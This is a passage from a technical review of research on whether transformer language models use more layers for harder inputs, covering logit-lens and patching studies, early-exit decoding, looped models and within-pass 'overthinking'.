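|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0 to +3 | +2 to +4 | 0 to +1 |
| 7B | 28 | 0 to +1 | 0 | −1 to 0 |
| 14B | 48 | +3 to +4 | +1 to +2 | 0 |
| 32B | 64 | 0 to +4 | −2 to −1 | −3 to −1 |

The changes are small but systematic. By the first measure, the transition comes later on AIME than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and at the same point in the other five. This shift probably reflects the difference between everyday text and mathematics rather than adaptation to difficulty, because there is no consistent shift between the two mathematics sets. From GSM8K to AIME, the same measure rises in three models, falls in four and stays the same in five.

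The two lens-based measures are also somewhat unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

They also compared ordinary models with DeepSeek's reasoning versions of them. At 14B and 32B parameters, the reasoning version's effective depth never exceeded the ordinary model's, by any measure on any dataset. They suggest that reasoning models do better because they reason over longer texts, not because they compute more for each token.

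The same explanation weakens their test of difficulty. A contest problem may need a longer solution even if its individual tokens are no harder to predict. If a model splits a hard problem into many easy steps, its average depth per token should stay stable, even if it uses more layers for hard tokens. The three datasets also differ in topic, format and length, and their answers aren't matched. The results fit the fixed-depth account, but they are weak evidence against truncation.

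### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a task that puts all the difficulty into one token. A story might say that Anna has a son called Ben and that Ben has a sister called Clara, and then end with "Therefore, Clara is Anna's", where the next word should be "daughter". Each hop is one relation in the chain. They generated 100 stories at every length from 2 to 10 hops, with no irrelevant facts and 14 possible answers, each a single token. They applied the logit lens at the last position in pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

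In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths, and it never got very high. In some larger models (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning), it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Phi-4-Reasoning lost some of its right answers again in the last layers.

Part of this gap could come from the models getting fewer long stories right. Suppose a model eventually solves 80% of short stories and 20% of long ones, and half of the right answers in each group appear by layer 24. Accuracy on the long stories then reaches 10% at layer 24. Accuracy on the short stories reaches 10% earlier, when only an eighth of their right answers have appeared. The gap would exist even though right answers emerge at the same pace in both groups.

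The total probability of the 14 family words avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model being right, and it also begins to rise later for long stories in the larger models. But "Clara is Anna's" calls for a family word however long the chain is. A delay in that probability therefore means that the model takes longer to arrive at the right *kind* of answer, which shouldn't require following the chain. Longer stories also contain more text, which could itself cause the delay. Padding the short stories with irrelevant sentences would help check this.

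The answers come from the same list at every story length, but Curth and colleagues didn't compare short and long stories with the same answer. If "brother" is the answer to long stories more often than to short ones, any bias toward predicting it in early layers affects the two groups differently.

### When information moves through the story

Their patching experiments come closer to matched answers. They began with stories made up only of brothers and sisters, so the correct answer was always "brother" or "sister", whatever the length. Then they changed one relation so that the correct answer became "uncle" or "aunt". Finally, they ran the changed story again with one state copied in from the original and measured how far the original prediction came back. With $m$ for the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, the recovery is

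$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}\right).$$

A value of 1 means that the copied state fully restored the prediction. Copying the state at the changed word works in the earliest layers but stops working once the information has moved to other positions. Copying the state at the last position has no effect until the information arrives there. The two curves show in which layers information about one relation leaves its word and reaches the last position.

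In most of the pretrained models tested, information left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer, and it also began to reach the last position at an earlier layer. When the experimenters repeated the test with more varied families, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer began to reach the last position earlier. Each setting used at most 30 stories.

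The models seem to start moving information sooner when there is more of it, which none of the three accounts predicts in its simplest form. If a model processed a short story using only the first part of its computation for a long one, both computations would begin at the same layer and the long one would finish later. If it ran the same computation over the same layers for every story, the timing wouldn't change. The earlier start might come from one mechanism with a flexible schedule or from two different mechanisms, and patching whole states can't identify which heads move the information.

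The all-sibling stories match the correct answers well, but their hop count overstates how much harder the long stories are. A brother's sister's brother is still a sibling (or the same person), so a chain of ten siblings needs hardly more reasoning than a chain of two. A story also counted even if the model answered incorrectly, as long as the model's prediction changed when the relation did.

### What fine-tuning changes

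Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories with two methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them, here only in the attention blocks. With both methods, the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training.

After full fine-tuning, accuracy on longer stories rose later in the network, especially in the larger models. This is the clearest case of right answers becoming readable in order of difficulty. After low-rank fine-tuning, the lens showed right answers emerging at about the same depth for every length. But patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers for longer chains, starting to mix information earlier and finishing later. The lens alone would have missed this change in the low-rank models.

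Full fine-tuning left the models unable to write ordinary text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, was 14.2 before training, 14.5 after low-rank fine-tuning and over 1,000 after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which the low-rank models still handled. This may be because they had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones.

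Full fine-tuning therefore shows that a transformer can learn to answer easy questions in earlier layers, but ordinary language models may be less able to do this because their early layers also have to process general text. Even in the fully fine-tuned models, the lens results don't distinguish truncation from fixed depth. A short story's answer could become readable early while the late layers keep increasing its lead over other answers, as with "Austin" and "Houston".

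### Does averaging explain the disagreement?

Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed these differences because they defined difficulty loosely, averaged over many tokens and used measures that are hard to interpret. Averaging could hide a large delay on a few tokens. If one token in 20 is hard and settles six layers later than it would in an easier problem, the average rises by only 0.3 layers.

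An appendix to the family-story study partially tests whether averaging over tokens hides adaptation. It repeats two of the older measures, the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream and the cosine between the addition and the stream, both at the last position alone and averaged over the whole prompt. If averaging does hide adaptation, the differences between short and long stories should be clearer at the last position. The opposite happened for the size of the additions in pretrained models, which in some middle and later layers was slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over the whole prompt, but not at the last position.

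The cosine between the additions and the stream also gave little support. Researchers often take a cosine near zero as a sign of new computation. In most model families, the cosine either did not differ with story length or was closer to zero for short stories. Only the fine-tuned models consistently showed more apparent new computation for longer stories.

So the older stream measures don't detect adaptation even when applied to a single token. The choice of measure seems to matter more. Averaging may still explain the lens-based results of Hu and colleagues, which the appendix doesn't repeat. It doesn't explain the depth score well, since that score uses the largest effect over later tokens and then averages over layers.

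Taking a maximum creates a different problem, because a longer text gives more chances for an extreme value. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) applied layer skipping to agents that work on a task over several turns. In an example with Qwen3-30B-Thinking on a coding task, skipping middle and late layers had little effect on later tokens in the first turn and much more by the fourth. They found the same change in other tasks and in a second model, and concluded that models allocate depth adaptively as reasoning becomes more complex. But the text also gets longer with every turn, and their measure takes the maximum over positions. Their checks with other samples and models don't separate complexity from length. Separating the two would require comparing a fourth turn with a first turn that follows an equally long stretch of irrelevant text.

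### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

All these experiments assume that a question with more hops makes the model take more steps in sequence. If so, the model should identify Texas before it arrives at "Austin". *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and for which they also got every single fact involved right.

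They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a placeholder in another prompt. That prompt contains short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, so the model continues by describing whatever the copied hidden state suggests. If the description mentions Texas, the hidden state counts as containing Texas. For each entity, they recorded the earliest layer whose hidden state produced a mention of it. For the 32-layer Llama model, the table compares the first intermediate entity, read at the question's subject (like "Dallas"), with the final answer, read at the last token.

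| Hops | First intermediate entity: average earliest layer | Final answer: average earliest layer | Questions where the answer comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

The last column covers only questions where both entities could be read at some layer (258, 185 and 116). For most of the four-hop questions, the answer was readable before the first entity it should depend on. The answer was also readable earlier on average for four-hop questions than for two-hop ones, the reverse of what we would expect if each hop added layers.

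Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and later selects the answer from them. A question that mentions a city, a company and a language may suggest the answer before the model has worked out how the three are related. If so, the model answers long questions at least partly by association, which supports the different-mechanism account.

These results call for caution because a lucky match can set the earliest readable layer, and common answers such as country names match by luck more often. The answers weren't matched across hop counts, so the answers to four-hop questions may simply be more common. When the team kept only the tenth of the generated descriptions most similar to the question, the order on Llama's four-hop questions held, but the gap between the averages shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the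 filter. In GPT-J, the final answer became readable later on average than the first intermediate entity at every hop count.

They also ran a causal test, copying states from a run with a corrupted subject into a normal run and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama, early states at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the subject. So although Llama is the model with the striking early answers on four-hop questions, it seems to depend less than GPT-J on the early states where those answers appear.

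Models that learn to chain facts through special training follow the expected order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that strongly represents the intermediate entity by layer 5, after which the probability of the final answer rises at a later position. Results from Yao and colleagues' small models, which look up intermediate people layer by layer, suggest why pretrained models might differ. With 500 invented people and 20 relations, 20,000 example questions were enough to teach two-hop reasoning. Three hops required ten times as many examples as two hops, and four hops required a hundred times as many. With too few examples, accuracy on new questions stayed below 10%, even though the training data contained every fact.

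The need for more training examples came mostly from the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the original 20,000 examples were enough for four-hop questions. Ordinary text probably contains many sentences that link a city to its state's capital, but few that link a person to the teacher of their instructor's instructor. A pretrained model may therefore chain facts for some familiar combinations and rely on association for others, so it may use different mechanisms for two questions with the same number of hops.

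## Stopping the computation early

If a model already has its answer to the Texas prompt at layer 4, a program should be able to stop there and get the same answer. In this technique, called early exit, the program stops the forward pass at an intermediate layer and uses that layer's prediction. Engineers use it mostly to save time and money, but it can also test whether skipping the late layers for one token changes the output.

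### How an early exit works

After each layer $l$, the program turns the residual stream into a provisional prediction and computes a confidence score $c_l$ between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the program outputs the top-ranked token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and checks again. The exit layer is

$$e = \min\{\,l : c_l \ge \lambda\,\},$$

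or the last layer if the score never gets that high. With a threshold of 0.8 and scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.85 after the first three layers, the program exits at layer 3. A lower threshold saves more layers and lets through more mistakes.

Skipping layers at one position removes information that later tokens may need. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, then copies a mixture of value vectors from the positions that match best. Layer 20 computes its keys and values from the streams that enter it. If the program exited at layer 10 when it predicted "Austin", no stream entered layer 20 at that position. When the next token needs all the layers, the attention heads in layer 20 have no key or value for that position.

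Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four existing remedies:

- Go back and compute the missing layers when a later token needs them. This gives up much of the saving.
- Never let a token exit later than the one before it, so that nothing is ever missing. This restricts where tokens can exit.
- Copy the state at the exit layer upwards and compute the missing keys and values from the copy, which is only an approximation.
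- Hide the position from the later layers. This damages the output unless the program exits late.

Their own remedy runs the exiting token through copies of the remaining layers compressed to 4 bits per weight. This makes generation 1.53 to 2.16 times faster on mathematics and code. But the token still passes through a rough version of every remaining layer, so the method's success isn't evidence that those layers were unnecessary.

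### From translation to CALM

In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019), Elbayad, Gu and colleagues built a translation model that can stop at a different layer for each word it writes. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its six-layer decoder writes the translation. They attached an output classifier to every decoder layer and trained all six classifiers together. On German-to-English translation, the model matched the accuracy of a standard transformer while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers.

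Most of that saving doesn't come from adjusting depth to each token's difficulty, since stopping at the third layer for every token already matched the standard six-layer model. Even a separate model with a single decoder layer scored 34.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 35.9 for six layers. The encoder had already processed the whole source sentence at full depth, which is presumably why the decoder needed so few layers.

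Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, usually shortened to CALM, extended the method to news summaries and question answering. They used a version of T5, another encoder-decoder model, with eight decoder layers, and again trained every layer to predict. They compared three exit signals:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the cosine similarity between the states before and after the current layer, which is high when the state has nearly stopped changing
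- a small classifier trained to judge whether the current top token will match the final one

The table gives the average number of decoder layers per token, with the estimated speed-up in brackets. The threshold for each signal was chosen so that the text would differ from the full model's by at most 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Exit signal | Summaries | Translation | Question answering |
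|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 2.62 (2.57×) | 1.76 (2.83×) | 1.03 (1.88×) |
| Hidden-state change | 7.97 (1.01×) | 2.84 (1.55×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 (2.04×) | 2.97 (2.00×) | 1.37 (1.11×) |

The probability gap used the fewest layers on all three tasks, but it requires scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer. On summaries, this roughly doubled the decoder's total arithmetic, and the speed-up was possible only because the next layer can start while the scoring is still running. The classifier takes almost no computation. Hidden-state change also takes little, but it often did worse than stopping every token at the same layer. This is to be expected, because the stream can keep changing long after the top token has settled.

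None of these signals measures difficulty, since a model can give high confidence to a wrong answer to a hard question or split its probability between two good continuations of an easy text. CALM lowers its threshold as the output gets longer, because a wrong token near the start can disrupt everything after it. With the usual setting for summaries and a base threshold of 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the first token to about 0.72 at the maximum length. A token near the end of a summary may therefore exit at an earlier layer than the same token near the start, even if the model's confidence in both is equal.

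### CALM's oracle and its guarantee

Schuster and colleagues estimated how much computation a perfect exit signal could save by using an oracle that is given the full model's output in advance. The oracle stops at the first decoder layer whose top token matches the final layer's. On summaries, it used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. It used about 1.3 layers for translation and 1.2 for question answering.

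These numbers are very low, but we can't infer from them how early predictions settle in a model like Llama. The encoder runs in full before the decoder starts, and every decoder layer was trained to predict the next word. The oracle also counts lucky matches, because it stops at the first-arrival layer rather than the settling layer.

The oracle filled in missing states by copying the exit-layer state to each skipped layer, which then computed its own keys and values from the copy. When Schuster and colleagues instead copied the already computed keys and values, ROUGE-L fell to 23.02. Each layer has its own key and value matrices, so one layer's keys are of little use to another.

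CALM's practical contribution is a guarantee on the output. Let $D$ measure how much the early-exit text differs from the full model's text, from 0 to 1. The user picks a tolerance $\delta$ and an error rate $\epsilon$, and the method finds a threshold for which

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})] \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, testing each one on a set of $n$ sample prompts. If $\hat{E}$ is the average difference on those prompts, a simple bound on the chance of seeing such a low average when the true average exceeds $\delta$ is

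$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2} \quad \text{for } \hat{E} < \delta.$$

The method keeps loosening the threshold while $p \le \epsilon$ and uses the last value that passed. For example, take 1,000 prompts, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%. A threshold with an average difference of 0.05 passes ($p = 0.007$), but one with an average of 0.08 fails ($p = 0.45$), even though 0.08 is within the tolerance. (CALM actually uses a somewhat tighter bound.)

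The guarantee holds on average over prompts from the same source as the samples, not for each sentence. It allows individual tokens to differ from the full model's as long as the texts stay similar overall.

### Small savings in recent models

Most language models today have no separate encoder, and their training rewards only the last layer's prediction. These models often produce poor text when they exit early. *FlexEE* (2026), which presents a system for faster inference, attributes this to intermediate layers that don't yet decode into good predictions. In Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, also training those layers to predict makes them easier to decode.

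In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) asked how much computation recent models could save without such training. They took 100 prompts from each dataset and used an oracle with a different rule from CALM's. At every token, the oracle runs the full model, applies the logit lens to each layer, and outputs the top token from the first layer whose logits have a cosine similarity of at least $\delta$ to the final logits. For each model and dataset, they chose the $\delta$ that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five percentage points.

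| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early | GSM8K layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0% | 53% → 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
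| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so skipping 4.69% of them means skipping an average of 1.5 layers per token. Llama3-8B also has 32, and its 0.18% is about one skipped layer for every 17 tokens. With 100 prompts, a loss of five points is five questions, so the scores are rough. We can learn very little from Qwen2-7B's result on MMLU, since 24% is about what a model would get by guessing among four options.

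Here, the share of layers skipped depends far more on the model than on the task. On GSM8K it ranges from zero to 4.48% across models, while most models skip shares of a similar order of magnitude on MMLU and GSM8K. Wei and colleagues also found that the similarity between intermediate and final hidden states varied little from one input to another. These results fit the fixed-depth account but support it only weakly. MMLU and GSM8K are different kinds of task, not easy and hard versions of one, and the similarity between whole hidden states can stay the same while the top token changes.

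The decline over model generations is also less clear than the title suggests. Wei and colleagues give each model a score that combines, at every layer, the similarity to the final logits with the share of layers still to run. The score falls from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.44 for a Llama 3.3 model, but rises from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, has the highest score, 0.59. The score also isn't a reliable guide to how much computation a model saves. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama2-7B but skipped about a fiftieth as many layers on MMLU.

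### Why a similarity rule misses early answers

Wei and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what early exit could save. They are really an upper bound for one rule, and a much stricter one than asking whether the top token is right. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and a model gives them these logits:

| | Austin | Houston | the | of | Similarity to final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
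| Layer 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Layer 20 | 5 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 0.99 |
| Final layer | 6 | 5 | −4 | −4 | 1 |

"Austin" already ranks first at layer 10, so CALM's oracle would stop there. A similarity rule with $\delta = 0.9$ would continue, because the model hasn't yet lowered the logits of "the" and "of". In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, nearly all the logits belong to tokens the model would never output, and the similarity depends mostly on them.

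The rule then stops at layer 20, where the logits closely resemble the final ones but "Houston" ranks first. So the similarity rule can reject an exit that would leave the prediction unchanged and accept one that changes it. Raising $\delta$ to 0.995 avoids the mistake, but then the model runs every layer. The savings in the table are probably so small because a threshold high enough to keep the right tokens also rejects most of the layers that already had them.

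An oracle that stopped wherever the top token matched the final one would have no such trade-off in this set-up. The algorithm runs the full model at every step, so no states are missing and the oracle would reproduce the full model's text exactly.

Hu's measurements of settling layers suggest that the two rules disagree in practice. In that study, GPT-OSS-20B had the largest share of late-settling tokens and Llama-3.1-8B the smallest. Yet under the similarity rule, GPT-OSS-20B skips the most, while Llama3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, skips almost nothing. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B's logits resemble the final ones from early on, while the top-ranked candidates keep changing order.

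Shen and Zou instead used top-token agreement. On GSM8K, they let Llama 3.2 1B stop at the shallowest exit that gave the same token as the last layer, and calculated a possible speed-up of 3.3 times with a 6% drop in accuracy. This calculation leaves out the computation needed to recover missing states and decide when to stop. They also added trained exit layers to the model, so both the training and the stopping rule contribute to the difference from Wei and colleagues' result. Still, a saving of 0.18% under a similarity rule is compatible with many top tokens settling halfway through the network.

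### Looped transformers and the truncation account

A looped transformer, which reuses one block of layers, can stop after fewer loops on an easy input. The truncation account then holds by design, because the easy input goes through the same components as a hard one, only fewer times. A looped model also needs only one copy of the capital lookup, which it could use in its first loop for Texas and in its second for Dallas.

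Missing states are also easier to handle. Every loop uses the same matrices to make keys and values, so when an earlier token exits before the final loop, later loops can read the keys and values from the last loop it completed. The design allows computation to stop early, but whether harder inputs use more loops depends on what the model learns, as it did for the MoEUTs trained on arithmetic.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that loops through a block of four layers, an average of 32 times during training. At test time, they stopped looping for each token when the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive loops fell below 0.0005. They had not trained the model to stop early, yet its score on a conversation benchmark barely changed (5.56 with early exits and 5.63 without).

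In a test on the first 50 questions from several MMLU subjects, the model took an average of 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Moral scenarios may be harder for this model, though most people wouldn't rank the two subjects that way. The average covers every token of a free-form answer, so the gap may instead arise because mathematical text contains more predictable tokens.

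Two of their other results show that the number of loops needed can change without the question getting harder. The model normally starts each token from a random state. Starting from the previous token's final state instead reduces the number of loops by one or two, much as an initial lead changes the layer where the choice between "Austin" and "Houston" settles. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy stops improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contains only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The questions are the same, and the examples should if anything make them easier, so the model seems to need the extra loops to use the additional text.

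Geiping and colleagues also say that their model needs only eight loops to get close to its best accuracy on HellaSwag, the task of choosing a sensible ending, but needs more on harder tasks. A table in the same paper casts doubt on this example of adaptation to difficulty, because it gives HellaSwag accuracy as 45.1% after eight loops and 65.2% after 32. However, the table may mix two ways of scoring the answers.

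### How many loops Ouro needs

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a family of models with up to four loops, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter model when it always stops after a given number of loops. The last two rows use a version trained to write out its reasoning.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
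|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 63.9% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 37.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The third and fourth loops add 3.7 points on the easier science questions (ARC-Easy), 6.1 on the harder ones (ARC-Challenge), and 21.3 on the AIME 2025 competition problems. Harder tests gain more from the extra loops, but other differences between the tests could explain part of this. The ARC-Challenge prompts contained 25 worked examples, and the ARC-Easy prompts contained eight. AIME solutions are also long, so a small chance of error at each token adds up. If stopping at two loops added a one-in-10,000 chance per token of a fatal mistake, that would cause a 500-token solution to fail 5% of the time and a 10,000-token solution to fail 63%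 of the time.

Ouro can also choose the number of loops itself. After loop $t$, a small trained gate gives the probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, assuming that the model hasn't stopped already. The program exits at the first loop where the total probability of having stopped reaches a threshold $q$:

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - \lambda_j) \ge q.$$

If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total rises from 0.2 to 0.6 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops.

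Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the gate from ordinary training has not learned to distinguish easy inputs from hard ones, although they conclude that it has. The gate scores about 64% on MMLU at an average of 2.5 loops. Giving two loops to a random half of the questions and three to the other half would use the same average, with an expected accuracy of 63.6%. A gate with extra training did better, at 66%. It was trained to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the prediction error, so its result is much better evidence that some inputs benefit more than others from a third or fourth loop.

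Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that nearly all tokens in the released Ouro models exit after loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and practically none exit after loop 1. Most tokens exit at the same loop as the token before them. Ouro therefore behaves roughly like a model with a fixed, smaller number of loops, although its design allows much more variation.

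They trace this to the training objective. If nothing in training encouraged early exits, every token would exit at the last loop. Ouro's training therefore penalises each token's exit probabilities for departing from an even spread over the four loops. Suppose four tokens exit with certainty, one at each loop. This is ideal if their difficulties differ, but each token gets the maximum penalty of $\log 4$ because its probabilities are as far from even as possible. Mishra and colleagues instead apply the penalty to the average over all tokens, which is perfectly even in this example and incurs no penalty. In 160-million-parameter models trained from scratch, the change produced exits at widely different loops. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were ones such as commas and spaces.

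Varying the number of loops a little may still be useful in the original models. With two loops for every token, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model averages 48.9% on six benchmarks. With the gate and an average of 2.3 loops, it gets 58.5%, compared with 62.1% with four loops. Extra loops for some tokens help, but giving them to random tokens might help too, so the comparison doesn't show that the gate assigns them to the hard ones.

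### When the designers fix the number of loops

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models in which a router decides how many times each token passes through a shared block. In the three-pass version, all tokens take the first pass, two-thirds take the second and one-third take the third. Bae and colleagues set these shares in advance, so the average is always two passes, however difficult the text is. The router can rank tokens within a text, but its pass counts can't be used to compare the difficulty of different texts.

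In Bae and colleagues' example, the ranking doesn't follow difficulty in any simple way. "People" and "Drugs" get three passes, "and" and a line break get two, and words of middling importance get one. The passes at "and" go into predicting the word after it, so they can't be compared directly with the finding that standard transformers usually settle predictions of function words first. Bae and colleagues say that depth follows the importance of a token's meaning, but that claim is hard to judge from one passage.

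Another version assigned each token a number of passes at the start, with a penalty to keep the groups balanced. It averaged 40.0% on a set of standard tests, compared with 42.6% when the model instead selected which tokens to process at each pass. A model that can vary the computation per token doesn't necessarily learn to estimate how much each token needs.

### What the skipped layers would have done

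A successful exit shows that the later layers were unnecessary for choosing that token. In the full model, those layers may still have raised its score further above those of other tokens, as they did for "Austin" over "Houston". Sometimes the skipped layers would have made the answer worse.

Later layers may also compute information used to predict later tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested this in Ouro by keeping the keys and values from only one loop while the model wrote its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 78.9% with those from the last loop, the same as normal, but only 18.7% with those from the first. The later loops evidently add information to a token's state that is needed to predict the following tokens, even if the token's own prediction was ready earlier. In CALM's summariser, however, the oracle performed almost as well when later tokens could attend only to the first-layer states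 of earlier ones, probably because they still had access to the whole article through the encoder.

We also can't infer from an early exit on an easy input what the same layers do on a hard one. If a standard transformer exits at layer 4 on the Texas prompt, the Dallas prompt will also go through those four layers, but it may rely on different components within them. Sharing weights between loops narrows the possibilities, but different inputs could still rely on different heads inside the block. In the model of Geiping and colleagues, the states of many tokens converge to a fixed point, after which more loops would change nothing. Other states keep circling, such as the one at the "3" in a mathematics question about a three-egg omelette.

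## Right answers that later layers overturn

Sometimes the right answer ranks first at an intermediate layer, but a wrong one ranks first at the end. Researchers call this overthinking. They also use the word for reasoning models that write far more than a problem needs, but that happens over thousands of tokens, each with its own forward pass. The overthinking discussed here happens within a single pass, so it can affect a model that answers with one word. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, the model overthinks when

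$$\mathrm{top}(p_l) = y^* \text{ for some } l < L, \quad \text{but} \quad \mathrm{top}(p_L) \ne y^*.$$

These cases bear on the three accounts because the late layers change the output on inputs that the earlier layers had apparently already handled.

### Image classifiers with extra exits

The idea comes from Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), who studied image classifiers in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. They attached six small classifiers to a network, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. In one version of the experiment, they froze the network and trained only these classifiers. Every image then gets six early predictions and a final one. They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

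Their definition of overthinking is broader than the one above. It also covers images that the network gets right both early and at the end, because the computation in between is wasted. They call overthinking destructive when the final answer is wrong. To measure the destructive effect, they counted an image as correct if any of the seven predictions was right. This "cumulative accuracy" was higher than the final accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. For the VGG-16 network on Tiny ImageNet, it was 75%, against a final accuracy of 59%.

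These gaps overstate what a real exit rule could recover. Cumulative accuracy counts an image as correct if any of the network's seven predictions is right, whereas an exit rule has to pick one without knowing the label. If there were only two classes, every image on which the prediction changed even once would count as correct.

Kaya and colleagues also tested a practical rule, a confidence threshold like CALM's. On Tiny ImageNet, even the best threshold improved the accuracy of the four frozen networks by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. The rule misses most of the overturned answers because the early classifiers gave them an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other right answers. The early classifiers learned from labelled images, so, as with the tuned lens, a right early prediction doesn't show that the network itself had already reached the answer.

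An attacker can train a classifier to label any image "dog" if it has a small white square in the corner. In the study's clearest example, Kaya and colleagues attached their early classifiers to a VGG-16 network with this flaw, which was 92% accurate on ordinary images. The square doesn't make the object in an image much harder to recognise, but it changes what the late layers do. On images with the square, the fourth early classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. Stopping at the first classifier with a confidence of at least 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%.

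### False examples in the prompt

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) looked for overthinking in language models by giving them prompts with false examples. In one toy task, the prompt might label every vegetable "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable", then end with "beet:". The right answer is still "plant/vegetable", but the examples suggest "sport".

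They tested eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 7B and four Pythia models) and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. The main experiments used 14 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. The prompts contained up to 40 examples. They used the logit lens to get a prediction at every layer.

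Models often favour one label whatever the text, so on tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as right if the right label's probability was above its own median for that dataset. This is a looser standard than ranking first in the vocabulary, and the right label doesn't have to be more probable than the other one.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with false examples as with correct ones. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at the "critical layers." In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. After these layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct examples and to fall with false ones.

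To find the cause, they set the outputs of the late layers to zero, either for whole layers or for only their attention heads or only their MLPs. The late layers were those after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Examples | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
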